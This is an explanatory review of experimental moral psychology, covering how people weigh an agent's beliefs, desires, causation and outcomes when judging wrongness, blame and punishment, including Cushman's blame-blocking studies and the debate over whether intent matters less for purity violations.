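# Intent, cause and outcome in human moral judgment

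## What the studies vary and what they ask

Psychologists use the term "moral judgment" for people's evaluation of an act, or of the person who did it, against a moral norm. Much of the research concerns harm. One person hurts another, or tries to, and an observer says how bad that was. The observer can consider both the outcome, which is what happens to the victim, and the mind of the agent, who is the person acting. The agent's mind includes what he believed would happen, what he wanted, and how he meant to bring it about.

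*When ignorance is no excuse* (Young and Saxe, 2011) uses the example of a hunter who fires at a bird and hits his companion to show that people generally forgive an accident. It contrasts him with a man who fires at his partner on purpose. If the second man misses, intent and outcome conflict. The first hunter caused the worse outcome, since he wounded his companion, but the second had the worse intent, since he was trying to shoot someone. An observer who ranks the two has to give more weight to either intent or outcome.

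### Intent crossed with outcome

Crossing intent with outcome gives four kinds of case.

| | Harm occurs | No harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent means to harm | Intended harm: he aims at his companion and hits him | Attempted harm: he aims at his companion and misses |
| Agent does not mean to harm | Accidental harm: he aims at a bird and hits his companion | No harm: he aims at a bird and his companion is untouched |

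Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, describes this two-by-two design as the field's standard tool. In his example, the agent believes that a substance is poison or believes that it is sugar, and the substance turns out to be one or the other.

He also thinks the table's simplicity is its worst fault. Nearly every story in this literature joins intent and outcome through an action, though the table presents them as separate. Its cells compare whether a state of mind led to an act and whether that act led to harm. The table therefore has no cell for a man who wishes his companion dead but stays at home, or for a companion killed by a falling branch while the hunter is asleep.

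The accidental cell also groups together people whom most observers would want to separate. One hunter checks his line of fire and is unlucky, while another fires at a rustling bush without looking. The second hunter is negligent, meaning he fails to take the care a reasonable person would. Cushman's review treats negligence as a failure of planning, in which the hunter carries out a plan he should have rejected, and would have rejected if he had thought about the likely results.

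### Belief, desire and plan

The row labelled "means to harm" contains at least two different states, belief (whether the agent expects the act to cause harm) and desire (whether the agent wants that harm). They usually go together, but *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) varies them separately. In one of its stories, Jenny is in a sculpture class, welding metal that her partner is holding. She either thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn her partner's hand or thinks the weld is safe, and she either wants to burn the hand or wants only to join the metal. In the two less familiar of the four combinations, Jenny expects the burn but does not want it, or wants it but believes that this weld will not cause it.

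In Cushman's later account, a plan is a mental representation of an action that the agent will perform to reach a goal. Desires set the goal, and beliefs supply the information about which actions lead to it. Plans matter because an agent can want, expect and cause a harm that doesn't happen in the way he planned. Suppose a hunter shoots at his companion and misses, but the noise of the shot loosens a rock that crushes the man. The hunter wanted and expected his shot to kill his companion, and it did. On one common definition in philosophy, an outcome is intentional when the agent desires and foresees it, so this killing looks intentional. It does not on the stricter definition that Cushman takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, because the death did not come about by the means the hunter had planned.

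Malle and Nelson (2003), in *Judging Mens Rea*, a paper on the "guilty mind" in criminal law, list five conditions that people ordinarily require before they call an action intentional. The person must want an outcome, believe the action will lead to it, intend to perform the action, be aware of performing it, and have the skill to carry it out. A novice at darts who aims for the triple 20 and hits it on his first throw doesn't meet the skill condition, because he hit it by luck.

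Having an intention therefore differs from acting intentionally. In a story from the same paper, a woman decides to annoy a colleague by calling him at home at six in the morning. Before she does, she dials her mother's number, and a switchboard fault connects her to the colleague instead. She intended to call him and did, but she did not call him intentionally.

Legal definitions of intent can be broader than what most people mean by the word. Australia's criminal code, as Malle and Nelson quote it, counts a result as intended if the person is merely aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. By that test, a dentist intends the pain she knows her patient will feel. When this report compares experiments, "intended harm" means harm the agent both expects and wants, unless a study defines it otherwise.

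The dentist also illustrates a distinction that belief and desire alone do not capture. Harm is a means when the agent needs it to reach the goal, and a side effect when the agent foresees it but does not need it. One test is whether the plan would still work without the harm. A painless filling would suit the dentist just as well, so the pain is a side effect. A robber who breaks a guard's fingers to get the combination of a safe needs the pain, or at least the fear of more of it, for his plan to work. He may take no pleasure in hurting the guard, so it is hard to answer yes or no to whether he wants the harm. In philosophy, the doctrine of double effect gives the difference between means and side effect moral importance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good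 even where causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be impermissible.

### Wrongness, blame and the other questions

Researchers also differ in what they ask. Some ask whether an act was wrong, others whether it was permissible, and others how much blame or punishment the agent deserves. Many have called all of these "moral judgment". Malle (2021) sorts these judgments into four classes in *Moral Judgments*.

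The simplest moral judgments are evaluations, which label something good or bad. They can apply to anything, including an event that nobody caused. Norm judgments concern what is permitted, required or forbidden, and they usually apply to intentional actions that have not yet taken place. Judgments of permissibility, such as whether a hunter may fire in a particular direction, are norm judgments.

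When people judge something wrong, they classify a past intentional action as a violation, taking the agent's reasons into account. Malle gives the example of a father who hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Hurting a child is generally wrong, but the father has done nothing wrong.

Blame applies to a person and covers unintentional as well as intentional harm. Judging blame therefore requires more information than judging wrongness: what the agent caused, whether he acted on purpose and for what reasons, and, if he did not act on purpose, whether he could and should have prevented the harm. English usage reflects this difference, since it is natural to ask "How much blame does he deserve for what happened?" but "How wrong was what happened?" sounds odd.

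Malle distinguishes judgments of character and punishment from these four. A judgment of character is an inference about what kind of person the agent is, and it can rest on a desire alone. Cushman's 2015 review gives the example of a man who has wished for years that his elderly neighbour would die of a heart attack. He has done nothing, and no court could punish him, but most people would think less of him. Punishment is a sanction, and researchers have measured it in ways that are hard to compare. They ask participants how much punishment someone deserves, have them recommend a prison sentence, or let them take money from another player in a laboratory game.

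So one can say without contradiction that the hunter who missed did the greater wrong and that the hunter who hit should receive some penalty. The classification is still a proposal. Malle acknowledges that not all studies that ask several of the questions about the same stories find that the answers differ. He also notes that older work often asked about "responsibility", a word that can mean causing something, having a duty, being capable of moral choice or deserving blame. The results of those studies are therefore hard to classify.

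### How a vignette experiment works

A vignette is a short written story whose details the researcher varies between versions to measure how they affect judgment. Jenny's story has a fixed background and three variable parts: her desire, her belief and the consequence (the partner's hand is burned, or the partner happens to let go in time). Each part has two settings, so the story has eight versions. Cushman wrote such sets for eight situations, including a carnival and a dentist's office, for a total of 64 stories. Each participant read eight stories, one for each situation, each with a different combination of belief, desire and consequence. Participants who rated wrongness answered "How wrong was [agent]'s behavior?" on a scale from 1, "Not at all", to 7, "Very much".

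In a within-subjects design, the same person rates several versions of a story. This cancels out differences in how people use the scale, because a harsh rater is harsh on every version. But participants can notice what changes between versions and may start to judge by it. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one version, and random assignment makes the groups comparable. This hides the comparison from participants but requires many more of them. Young and Saxe used this design, giving each participant one story. Cushman's design mixes the two, because different participants answered the wrongness and blame questions.

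The statistics are easier to follow with small numbers. Here are two invented sets of average wrongness ratings.

| Story | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at a bird, companion unhurt | 1 | 1 |
| Aims at a bird, hits companion | 2 | 1 |
| Aims at companion, misses | 5 | 4 |
| Aims at companion, hits | 6 | 6 |

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes. In set A, the two stories with bad intent average 5.5 and the two with innocent intent average 1.5, so the main effect of intent is 4 points. The stories with an injury average 4 and those without average 3, so the main effect of outcome is 1 point. Set B has the same main effects, but the effect of an injury varies with intent. In set A an injury adds one point whatever the hunter was aiming at, while in set B it adds two points if he was aiming at his companion and nothing if he was aiming at a bird. Set B therefore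 has an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other.

The "share of variance explained" puts such effects on a common scale. The calculation starts with the sum of the squared distances between each rating and the overall average. For set A, where the average is 3.5, this total is 6.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 6.25 = 17. Replacing each rating with the average for its level of intent (1.5, 1.5, 5.5, 5.5) and repeating the calculation gives 16. Intent therefore explains 16/17 of the variance, or 94%, and outcome explains the remaining 6%. In set B the total is 18, of which intent accounts for 16, or 89%, while outcome and the interaction account for 1 each.

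Real ratings also contain error, which accounts for part of the variation. The percentages depend on how far the writer varied each factor. For example, a story whose outcomes range from a bruise to a death gives outcome more room to affect the ratings than one whose outcomes range from a bruise to nothing. The percentages also depend on what the researcher averages first. Cushman's main analysis used the mean rating of each story, and this averaging removed much of the disagreement between individual readers before he calculated any percentages. A figure of 60% for belief in such an analysis would describe variation in the mean ratings, not how much of anyone's thinking was about belief.

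### What vignettes leave out

The cases are hypothetical, and the answers have no real consequences. Participants can mark a 6 for punishment without any burden to themselves, whereas Malle points out that punishing a stranger in daily life is burdensome and uncertain.

A more specific problem is that vignettes state the agent's mental state, as in "Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand." A real witness would see a torch, a piece of metal and an injury, and would have to infer what Jenny wanted. Vignettes therefore test how people use a known intention, and provide little evidence of how well they detect one. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Mental states* that mental states have less influence outside the laboratory for this reason, though they add that real outcomes can also be hard to trace.

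Participants also fill in details that a story leaves out. If they read that a hunter hit his companion, they may conclude that he was careless, so a change meant to affect only the outcome also changes how they see his state of mind. Participants interpret questions in a similar way. It is unclear what it means for an accident to be "forbidden", so they may rate the act that led up to it or answer a question about blame instead.

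Most participants have been Western students or internet users. Young and Saxe paid online workers ten cents for about a minute's work, and Cushman used volunteers who visited a website. Malle and Nelson conceded in 2003 that nobody had compared models of intentional action across cultures. Later fieldwork suggests that intent matters less in moral judgment in some societies.

### A rule that looks only at outcomes

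An outcome-only rule is one whose verdict depends only on the end result. If *o* is the victim's final state, the verdict is some function *f*(*o*), so two stories with the same *o* must get the same verdict. This is stricter than what psychologists usually mean when they say that someone judges "by outcomes", since they normally assume that the agent caused the result. Strict liability in law is similar to an outcome-only rule, but it also depends on facts other than the result. Kupfer and colleagues describe how many jurisdictions now hold a dog's owner liable for its first bite whether or not he knew the dog was dangerous, but the verdict still depends on who owns the dog. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget claimed that young children judge mostly by results, which is also close to the outcome-only rule but not identical to it.

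If people judge by outcome alone, they should rate intended and accidental harm equally when the injury is the same, and attempted harm the same as no harm. Intent should therefore have no main effect in the two-by-two table. People should also give the hunter the same verdict whether his bullet or an unrelated rockfall killed his companion. A consistent difference in any of these comparisons would count against the outcome rule. The strongest evidence against it would be people judging a hunter who aimed at his companion and missed more harshly than one who hit him by accident, because no rule that gives harsher verdicts for worse results can produce that order, however the ratings are scaled.

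Evidence that outcomes affect moral judgment does not show that only outcomes matter, because a judge who weighs both intent and outcome would show the same effect. A defender of the outcome-only rule could instead argue that deliberate and accidental shootings have different outcomes, since the victim of a deliberate shot may also feel betrayed or fear a second attempt. A fair test therefore has to hold fixed everything that happens to the victim, including what the victim learns about the shooter. Each question, such as how wrong the act was or how much punishment it deserves, also needs a separate test, because the rule might predict answers about punishment fairly well even if it predicts answers about wrongness badly.

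## Experiments that vary belief, desire and outcome separately

If people judged only by outcome, Jenny's beliefs and wishes would make no difference to how they judge her, as long as her partner's hand ended up in the same state. Cushman could test this separately for belief and desire because his 2008 stories cross each with the outcome. He was also trying to settle a disagreement among psychologists. Followers of Piaget had reported that adults judge mainly by intention and condemn a harmful intention even when nobody gets hurt. Attribution theorists, who study how people explain behaviour and assign responsibility for it, held that adults first ask who caused a harm and only then consider intention. Cushman noticed that the Piagetians had usually asked whether someone behaved wrongly or naughtily, while the attribution theorists had asked about blame, responsibility and punishment. Both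 groups could be right if people weigh intention and causation differently when answering these two kinds of question.

### Four questions about the same stories

Cushman therefore asked each of four separate groups of 160 people a different question. In Experiment 1, one group rated how wrong the agent's behaviour was and another rated how much blame the agent deserved. In Experiment 2, one group rated the behaviour from "Permissible" to "Forbidden" and another rated how much the agent should be punished. All four scales had seven points. Cushman discarded the data of anyone who answered a question in under four seconds, which he took to be the minimum time needed to read and respond.

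In these two experiments, when Jenny fails to burn her partner, nothing else burns the partner either. Each group of 160 people read the same 64 stories. Each person rated eight of them, which gave 1,280 ratings per group, or about 20 per story. Cushman averaged the ratings for each story and calculated how much of the variation between versions of each situation came from belief, from desire and from the outcome. To count as significant, an effect had to recur across the sculpture class, the carnival, the dentist's office and the other situations, which guards against a result that depends on one odd story. The drawback is that the main tests rest on eight situations rather than 160 people. When Cushman compared the questions, he repeated the analysis on individual ratings and found the same pattern.

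| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome | Interactions and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% | 14% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% | 13% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% | 15% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% | 12% |

(Cushman gives the last figure for punishment as 10%, but his other three leave 12%.)

The answers about wrongness and permissibility were almost identical. The outcome had a statistically significant effect on both, but it was tiny compared with the effect of belief. For blame and punishment, the outcome's share was about seven times as large, but belief and desire together still explained roughly three times as much as the outcome did.

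People who rated blame were no harsher on average than people who rated wrongness, but their ratings depended on different things, and the difference was largest for attempted harm. If Jenny means to burn her partner but the partner happens to let go, this luck lowers ratings of blame more than ratings of wrongness. An injury that Jenny neither expected nor wanted also affected blame more, raising it above what the same injury added to wrongness. Punishment ratings differed from wrongness ratings in the same way for both attempted and accidental harm.

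The word "blame" can refer to causation alone, as when people blame the rain for a cancelled picnic, so some participants may have reported only that Jenny caused the burn. Cushman answers this objection with the punishment ratings, because recommending punishment does more than identify a cause. The outcome explained about as much of the punishment ratings as of the blame ratings, so the double meaning of "blame" is unlikely to have produced the effect.

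### Why belief outweighs desire

Belief explained three times as much of the variance in judgments of wrongness as desire did. Cushman finds this intuitive. In his examples, someone who serves a guest a cake she believes is poisoned has done wrong even if she has no wish to hurt the guest, while someone who serves a cake hoping it is poisoned, but without any belief that it is, has done nothing wrong.

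The examples work because belief connects the agent's mind to the particular act. The first host knows what she is choosing when she picks up the plate. The second host's hope is unpleasant, but it doesn't affect what she does, since she would have served the same cake in the same way if she had liked her guest. Questions about wrongness are about acts, so it makes sense that people give more weight to what the agent thought the act would do than to what the agent hoped.

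Cushman acknowledges that readers may infer a character's desire from her belief, or her belief from her desire. If Jenny expects the burn and welds anyway, a reader may conclude that she secretly wants it, or at least doesn't care, and some of the effect credited to belief is then due to desire or indifference. The shares also depend on how far a story varies each factor, so desire might have counted for more if the story had described years of hatred.

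The ratio also depends on the question asked. For punishment, desire explained nearly as much of the variance as belief did (30% versus 38%). People may punish partly because of what they expect the agent to do next, and a person who wants to hurt someone remains dangerous after a mistaken belief has been corrected. The experiment does not test that explanation.

### Blame when no harm occurs

Attribution theory predicts that an agent's mental state and the outcome will interact. If people blame only those who have caused a harm, they should not blame an agent who causes none, whatever she believed or wanted. If they also require a bad intention, then of the four hunters in the table of intent and outcome, only the man who aims at his companion and hits him deserves blame. Suppose people rate his blame at 6 and that of the other three at 1. Intent then explains a third of the variance in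 the ratings, outcome another third, and their interaction the rest.

Cushman found almost no interaction between belief, desire and outcome. Two interactions in the blame ratings were significant, but each accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance. All the interactions and error together accounted for 15%, less than half of what the strict theory predicts for a single interaction. The punishment ratings showed no significant interactions. Each factor added about the same amount to the ratings whatever the others were. For example, malicious beliefs and desires raised blame by about as much when the partner let go in time as when the metal burned the partner.

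Cushman calls this result unexpected, and especially notable for blame, because the standard attribution model makes causing the harm a precondition of blame. The result means that people blame someone who tried to cause harm but caused none, and that they also blame someone a little for harm she neither foresaw nor wanted. With only eight situations, the experiment could have missed a small interaction, but if causing harm were truly a precondition of blame, the interaction would have been large. In his third experiment, Cushman rewrote the harmless endings so that a different piece of hot metal burned the partner anyway, and he found an interaction that accounted for about 5% of the variance.

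### Whether the pattern holds for incest and taboo food

All of Cushman's stories describe one person injuring another. Young and Saxe asked whether intent matters as much for purity violations, psychologists' term for acts such as incest or eating taboo food that many people condemn as disgusting or defiling. In their first experiment, 241 people each judged one story. The harm stories involved poison or a food allergy, and the purity stories involved sex with a parent or sibling, eating one's own dead dog, or drinking urine.

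On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated intentional harm at 6.68 and accidental harm at 2.05. The rating for incest fell only from 6.03 to 4.24 when the agent did not know that the partner was a relative, and the rating for eating or drinking the taboo substances fell from 6.29 to 5.28. Participants partly excused every kind of act when the intent was innocent, but they excused harm far more than the others.

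Young and Saxe checked several other explanations. Readers did not find accidental incest more upsetting than accidental poisoning, or think the agent had more control, knowledge or intent. They also were not just using the wrongness scale to report disgust. When the same people answered both questions, they rated intentional incest about a point more wrong than accidental incest, but the half-point difference in their disgust ratings was not statistically significant.

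The strongest evidence against an outcome-only rule comes from their fourth experiment, which added failed attempts. For harm, participants rated the attempt at 6.00 and the accident at 3.16, so they judged the person who hurt nobody much more harshly than the person who hurt someone. For incest, the ratings were close, at 4.20 for the attempt and 4.40 for the accident. A fifth experiment showed that people judging incest also consider what nearly happened. They rated the attempt at 5.65 if a fire alarm interrupted two actual siblings, but at 4.20 if the agent slept with a person he wrongly took for his sister. The equivalent difference did not affect judgments of harm. Some of these groups were very small, however. The fourth experiment's comparison of intentional with attempted incest involved 22 people in all.

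Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, repeated one of the earlier experiments with five times as many participants. They preregistered their method and analysis, recruited 400 people and analysed data from 383. They found the same interaction as the original study, and it was somewhat larger. Innocent intent clearly reduced the judged wrongness of incest, but reduced that of poisoning more. The replication also kept the original's weakest feature. It used a single story about a poisoned cousin to represent all harm and a single story about a long-lost sibling to represent all impurity, so even the larger sample cannot show whether the result would hold with different stories.

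Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur challenged this in *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations*, also from 2020. They objected especially to the story about the dog. In the "accidental" version, the narrator thinks he is cooking beef, but his partner has still put the family pet in the freezer as meat, so a reader who rates the story as wrong may be judging the partner. They also pointed out that intent matters in the law on such acts. Hawaii's statute on public defecation applies to people who do it "intentionally or knowingly" and exempts those with a medical condition.

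They matched the stories closely. In one, Jason bakes a birthday cake for ten guests with flour that contains either weevils (disgusting) or bits of glass (harmful), and he either notices and bakes the cake anyway or doesn't notice. Each of 237 people judged 14 such situations on a scale from 0 to 6. Harmful acts averaged 4.58 when intentional and 1.73 when not, and disgusting acts averaged 4.14 and 1.81. The drop was slightly smaller for disgust, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .079). In a second study, 401 people judged either everyday disgusting acts or the bizarre ones common in earlier research, such as eating a pet or drinking urine. Intent made a difference of nearly three points in both sets, so the strangeness of the older stories does not by itself explain why intent had seemed to matter so little.

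A non-significant difference does not show that two effects are equal. Sweetman and McManus calculated that the matched study, with 14 situations, had at most a 25% chance of finding a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the smallest they considered meaningful (*Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, manuscript on the Boston College Morality Lab website). Recruiting more readers would not have helped, because each story has its own peculiarities, which average out only when there are more stories.

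Sweetman and McManus therefore wrote four new variants of each situation, for a total of 70, and analysed answers from 226 people in a preregistered replication. Intent had a large effect on both kinds of act, at 1.31 standard deviations for harm and 1.04 for purity. This time the difference between the two effects was significant, at 0.27 standard deviations, and it stayed almost the same when they adjusted for how weird readers found each act.

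They also reanalysed the 2020 data. The original analysis assumed that the steps between ratings were equal, so that the difference between 0 and 1 was the same as the difference between 5 and 6. That assumption is doubtful because the ratings bunched at both ends of the scale. When they used a model that relies only on the order of the ratings, the earlier non-significant result became barely significant (p = .04). They had not preregistered this reanalysis.

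The next table shows how many points worse people rated the intentional version of an act than the accidental one. All the scales have seven points.

| Study | Harm | Purity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Saxe, incest | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Young and Saxe, taboo food and drink | 4.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Kupfer and colleagues, 2020, matched stories | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Sweetman and McManus, matched stories | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

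The two matched studies found a difference of the same size, but it was distinguishable from zero in only one of them. The larger study gives the better estimate, that intent counts for about a fifth less in judgments of purity than in judgments of harm. In their 2026 review, Kupfer and colleagues conclude that mental states play an equal role in both, citing the matched experiments, a 2022 study by Kollareth and Russell and a forthcoming one from Iran. "Nearly equal" would fit these figures better. However, they make a good point that people may feel disgust regardless of intent and still consider intent in their moral judgments. Similarly, anyone who sees a stabbing feels horror whether or not it was an accident, but would still want to know if it was before judging the person with the knife.

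The question remains unresolved for incest, because the matched stories involve vomit, insects and excrement but not sex. The only direct replication for incest used a single story. A small difference also cannot settle the original dispute, which was over whether the mind has separate systems for different kinds of wrong. Sweetman and McManus note that their result is equally consistent with several specialised systems and with one system that adjusts to its subject.

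### Praise and character

According to the 2026 review, people blame someone much less for a bad result if it was outside the person's control, but lack of control reduces praise for a good result to a lesser extent. Learning that an act was intentional also increases blame for bad behaviour more than it increases praise for good behaviour.

Motive affects praise separately from intent. People praise a helpful act more if the helper seems to have wanted to help, and less if the helper acted for personal gain or under pressure. A donor who gives to impress an employer, for example, intends the donation but gets less credit for it.

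The review suggests that the difference comes from the harm a mistake can do. Blame harms its target and may provoke retaliation, so it is worth checking whether the person meant to do it, while misplaced praise harms hardly anyone. This explanation is plausible, but the findings the review cites show only that people are less careful with praise, not why.

Judgments of character depend heavily on mental states and can differ from judgments of the act. The review describes a study in which participants approved of killing one person to save several others but thought badly of an agent who wanted to do the killing. In another, a chief executive asked for either a cash bonus or a marble table engraved with his own likeness. Participants considered neither request wrong, yet they thought worse of the man who wanted the table. Nobody in that story was harmed, or expected or wanted harm, but the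 request revealed something about the man. Cushman's finding that belief outweighs desire should therefore not be extended to judgments of character, where what a person wants may be the main evidence.

### When nobody states what the agent thought

Readers do not always fully believe what a story states about an agent's thoughts and desires. When Young and Saxe asked whether the agent had poisoned a co-worker intentionally, people who had read the intentional version gave an average of 5.15 out of 7 and people who had read the accidental version gave 2.20, so some doubt evidently remained in both groups.

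The stories also leave out degrees of belief. Jenny thinks either that the heat will burn her partner or that the weld will cause no injury. Many real cases fall between these two, such as a driver who knows he is tired or a welder who vaguely remembers a warning. Criminal law has a separate category, recklessness, for people who knowingly take an unjustified risk. A design with only two levels of belief cannot show how judgments change as the risk an agent foresees rises from slight to nearly certain.

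Observers' uncertainty could change the variance shares even if their moral views stayed the same. Suppose a witness watches the welding instead of reading about it. From what she sees, she is 70% sure that Jenny expected the burn when Jenny did, and 30% sure when Jenny did not. If she scales her judgment by her confidence, belief now moves her rating by only 0.4 of the full amount. Explained variance depends on the square of an effect, so belief's contribution shrinks to 0.16 of its former size. With the same shrinkage for desire, the contributions of belief, desire and outcome to blame go from 50, 13 and 22 to about 8, 2 and 22. The outcome becomes the largest of the three, although the witness cares as much as before about what Jenny believed and wanted. The confidence levels are invented, but any level short of certainty would shrink the contributions of belief and desire. If people outside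 the laboratory seem to judge mostly by results, they may consider intent unimportant, or they may just be unsure what was intended.

Observers also have to decide whether to look for evidence of intent. In the 2026 review, Kupfer and colleagues argue that people investigate an agent's state of mind when they expect the answer to be worth the effort, and otherwise rely on the outcome or on visible signs of care, such as whether the agent took precautions. Participants who read a vignette don't have to make this decision, because the agent's state of mind is already described in the text.

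Observers' conclusions may also depend on who the agent is. The review cites an experiment by Mark Alicke in which a driver causes an accident while speeding home to hide something from his parents. The driving and the crash were the same in both versions, but participants attributed a more reckless or selfish state of mind to the driver if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present.

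## Experiments on who or what caused the harm

In Cushman's first two experiments, whether the partner was burned and whether Jenny caused it changed together, so some of the apparent effect of the outcome may have been an effect of causation. His third experiment separates the two. The partner's hand is burned in all eight versions, by Jenny's weld in half of them and by the other piece of hot metal in the rest. Someone who judged only by outcome would therefore reach the same verdict in every version.

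### The same burn from two sources

Cushman kept the eight situations, varied belief and desire as before, and put each of three questions to a new group of 160 people. The table shows how much of the variance in their ratings each factor explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Cause | Interactions and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 64% | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Blame | 25% | 3% | 56% | 17% |
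| Punishment | 36% | 10% | 36% | 18% |

(The blame figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Whether Jenny caused the burn explained twice as much of the variance in blame as her belief and desire together. For punishment, causation mattered as much as belief. Belief still dominated judgments of wrongness, much as in the first experiment.

Cushman found an interaction here between belief and causation, and it was about the same size for blame and punishment. Jenny's belief made more difference when her weld caused the burn. The shares in the table imply that when something else caused it, her belief still affected blame roughly 40% as much. If causing harm were a precondition of blame, her belief should have had no effect in that case.

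Ratings of blame and punishment were clearly lower in the third experiment than in the first two, mainly in the stories where Jenny did not cause the burn. People who read that Jenny tried and failed to burn her partner blamed her less if the partner was then burned by chance than if the partner went home unhurt. Cushman calls this blame blocking. He had predicted it from his theory, though he admitted that the prediction was quite counterintuitive.

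The comparison has a weakness because the groups read different sets of stories. Someone who reads eight stories that all end in an injury may use the top of the scale, marked "Very much", differently from someone who reads a mixture. Cushman designed a fourth experiment to remove this problem.

### Poppy seeds and hazelnuts

Brown, a runner, wants to kill his rival Smith before a championship race. He is sure, wrongly, that Smith is fatally allergic to poppy seeds, and he sprinkles some on Smith's salad at a banquet. The seeds do nothing. In one version, Smith finishes the salad and is fine. In the other, he dies because the salad already contained hazelnuts, to which he really is fatally allergic. The hazelnuts are there by chance, so there is no second culprit to draw punishment away from Brown.

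Each participant read one version, imagined being on the jury and chose a sentence from nine options: none, six months, and longer terms up to life. With 200 people per version, the sentences overall did not differ reliably between versions (p = .11). But 34.5% of people gave Brown no prison time if Smith died, compared with 19.5% if Smith was unharmed. Cushman noticed this difference only when he inspected the distribution, so he checked it on a new sample of 100 people per version. The figures in that sample were 45% and 16%.

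More people let Brown off when his rival was dead, the opposite of what we would expect if people gave harsher verdicts for worse outcomes. Most people still sent him to prison in both versions.

Among those who did punish Brown, the length of the sentence did not differ significantly between versions. Cushman takes this to mean that people either disregard Brown's intent completely or give it full weight. This inference is shaky because Smith's death may have led the most lenient jurors to choose "none". The remaining jurors would then be harsher to begin with, which could hide a reduction in the sentences each of them gave. The experiment also used only one pair of stories, and the paper's text of the fatal version mistakenly gives the hazelnut allergy to Brown instead of Smith. Cushman asked for replications with new stories.

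### One sequence or two competing verdicts

Cushman ran these experiments to choose between two accounts of how people reach a verdict. In the single-process model, people judge cause first and then intention, as in attribution theory, and combine the answers into one verdict. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) defend a stepwise view of this kind. They argue that observers "blame people, not physics", and so must first establish that an agent caused the bad event.

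In the two-process model, an observer reaches two verdicts through separate processes. In the causal process, the observer starts from a harm, looks for whoever caused it and condemns that person. In the mental-state process, the observer starts from an action, considers the person's mental state and condemns anyone who expected or wanted harm. The two verdicts compete when they conflict. Cushman thinks the causal process contributes mainly to blame and punishment, and that judgments of wrongness depend on the mental-state process.

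| Case | Verdict from causation | Verdict from mental state |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm | Guilty | Guilty |
| Accidental harm | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Failed attempt, no harm | None, as there is no harm to explain | Guilty |
| Failed attempt, same harm by chance | Not guilty | Guilty |

The models make different predictions for the last two rows. If Smith is unharmed, people have no reason to look for a cause, so they judge Brown by his intent. If Smith dies, they look for a cause, find that it was the hazelnuts and clear Brown. For some people, this verdict overrides the one based on intent. A single-sequence model instead predicts that people should clear Brown in both cases, because he never caused harm.

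A looser single-process model, in which people add up the considerations, also does not predict blame blocking. Let *M* stand for how malicious the agent's beliefs and desires are, *C* for whether he caused harm (1 or 0) and *O* for whether harm occurred (1 or 0). Blame is then *aM* + *bC* + *cO*, where the weights *a*, *b* and *c* are zero or more. Brown has the same *M* in both versions, and his *C* is always 0. His blame is therefore *aM* if Smith lives and *aM* + *c* if Smith dies, so Smith's death cannot lower it.

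Two simpler explanations need no second process. The extra harm might distract people from Brown, or people might have a fixed amount of condemnation and direct some of it elsewhere. Cushman rejects both, arguing that they should also lower wrongness ratings, which he describes as unchanged. But in his data, wrongness ratings were slightly but statistically significantly lower in the third experiment than in the first, so distraction may explain part of the effect.

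### Attempts to replicate blame blocking

Prochownik and Cushman (2019) report the most direct replication in *Outcomes Speak Louder than Actions*. They first tested 1,280 Americans on 16 new scenarios, half about bodily injury and half about property damage. Participants again assigned less punishment when the intended harm happened by chance. The size of the effect varied between scenarios for reasons the researchers could not identify, but it did not depend on whether the harm was to people or property.

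They then repeated the poppy-seed experiment with a preregistered plan. After excluding those who misunderstood the story, they had 420 people per version. When Smith died, 35% of people gave Brown no punishment, compared with 18% when Smith lived. These figures are almost exactly the same as Cushman's original ones.

This second study also tested whether people had misunderstood the question. "How much prison time does Brown deserve?" could mean "for the poppy seeds" or "for Smith's death", and Brown deserves none for a death he did not cause. People who had read the fatal version said afterwards which meaning they had in mind.

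| What people thought the punishment was for | Share of the group | Gave no punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkling the poppy seeds | 56% | 22% |
| Both the poppy seeds and the death | 24% | 43% |
| Smith's death | 19% | about 63% |

(The last figure is worked out from the other two and the overall 35%.)

With the third group removed, the difference between versions shrank from 17 percentage points to 10 but remained significant. Prochownik and Cushman conclude that ambiguity cannot explain the whole effect, but acknowledge that the effect was weak and perhaps absent in the largest group, the people who took the question to be about the poppy seeds. This group let Brown off 22% of the time when Smith died and 18% when he lived, a difference that was not significant. This fits the two-process model, since someone who ignores the death has no reason to look for its cause, but ambiguity would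 produce the same pattern. People also explained how they had read the question only after choosing a sentence, and some may have picked the explanation that fitted their choice.

Those who had both the attempt and the death in mind gave a mean sentence of 3.57 on the nine-step scale for the two together and 3.29 for the attempt alone. Malle and his co-authors have suggested that people average a high level of blame for the attempt with a low level for the death, but that should have made the overall sentence lower than the one for the attempt.

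Evidence from Poland is less consistent. Prochownik and Unterhuber (2018), in *Does the Blame Blocking Effect for Assignments of Punishment Generalize*, found blame blocking among 262 people without legal training, but only when they answered a longer question with an instruction to consider the agent's complete set of behaviours. Smith's fate made no difference when the question used Cushman's shorter wording. An earlier study of law students had found the opposite, and the wording did not matter in the American experiment.

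In principle, lawyers should not show blame blocking, because Western criminal law generally treats a coincidental harm as irrelevant to liability for an attempt. In a second Polish experiment, first-year law students showed blame blocking, but students with more than a year of training did not. A third experiment, with 318 people, did not replicate this difference.

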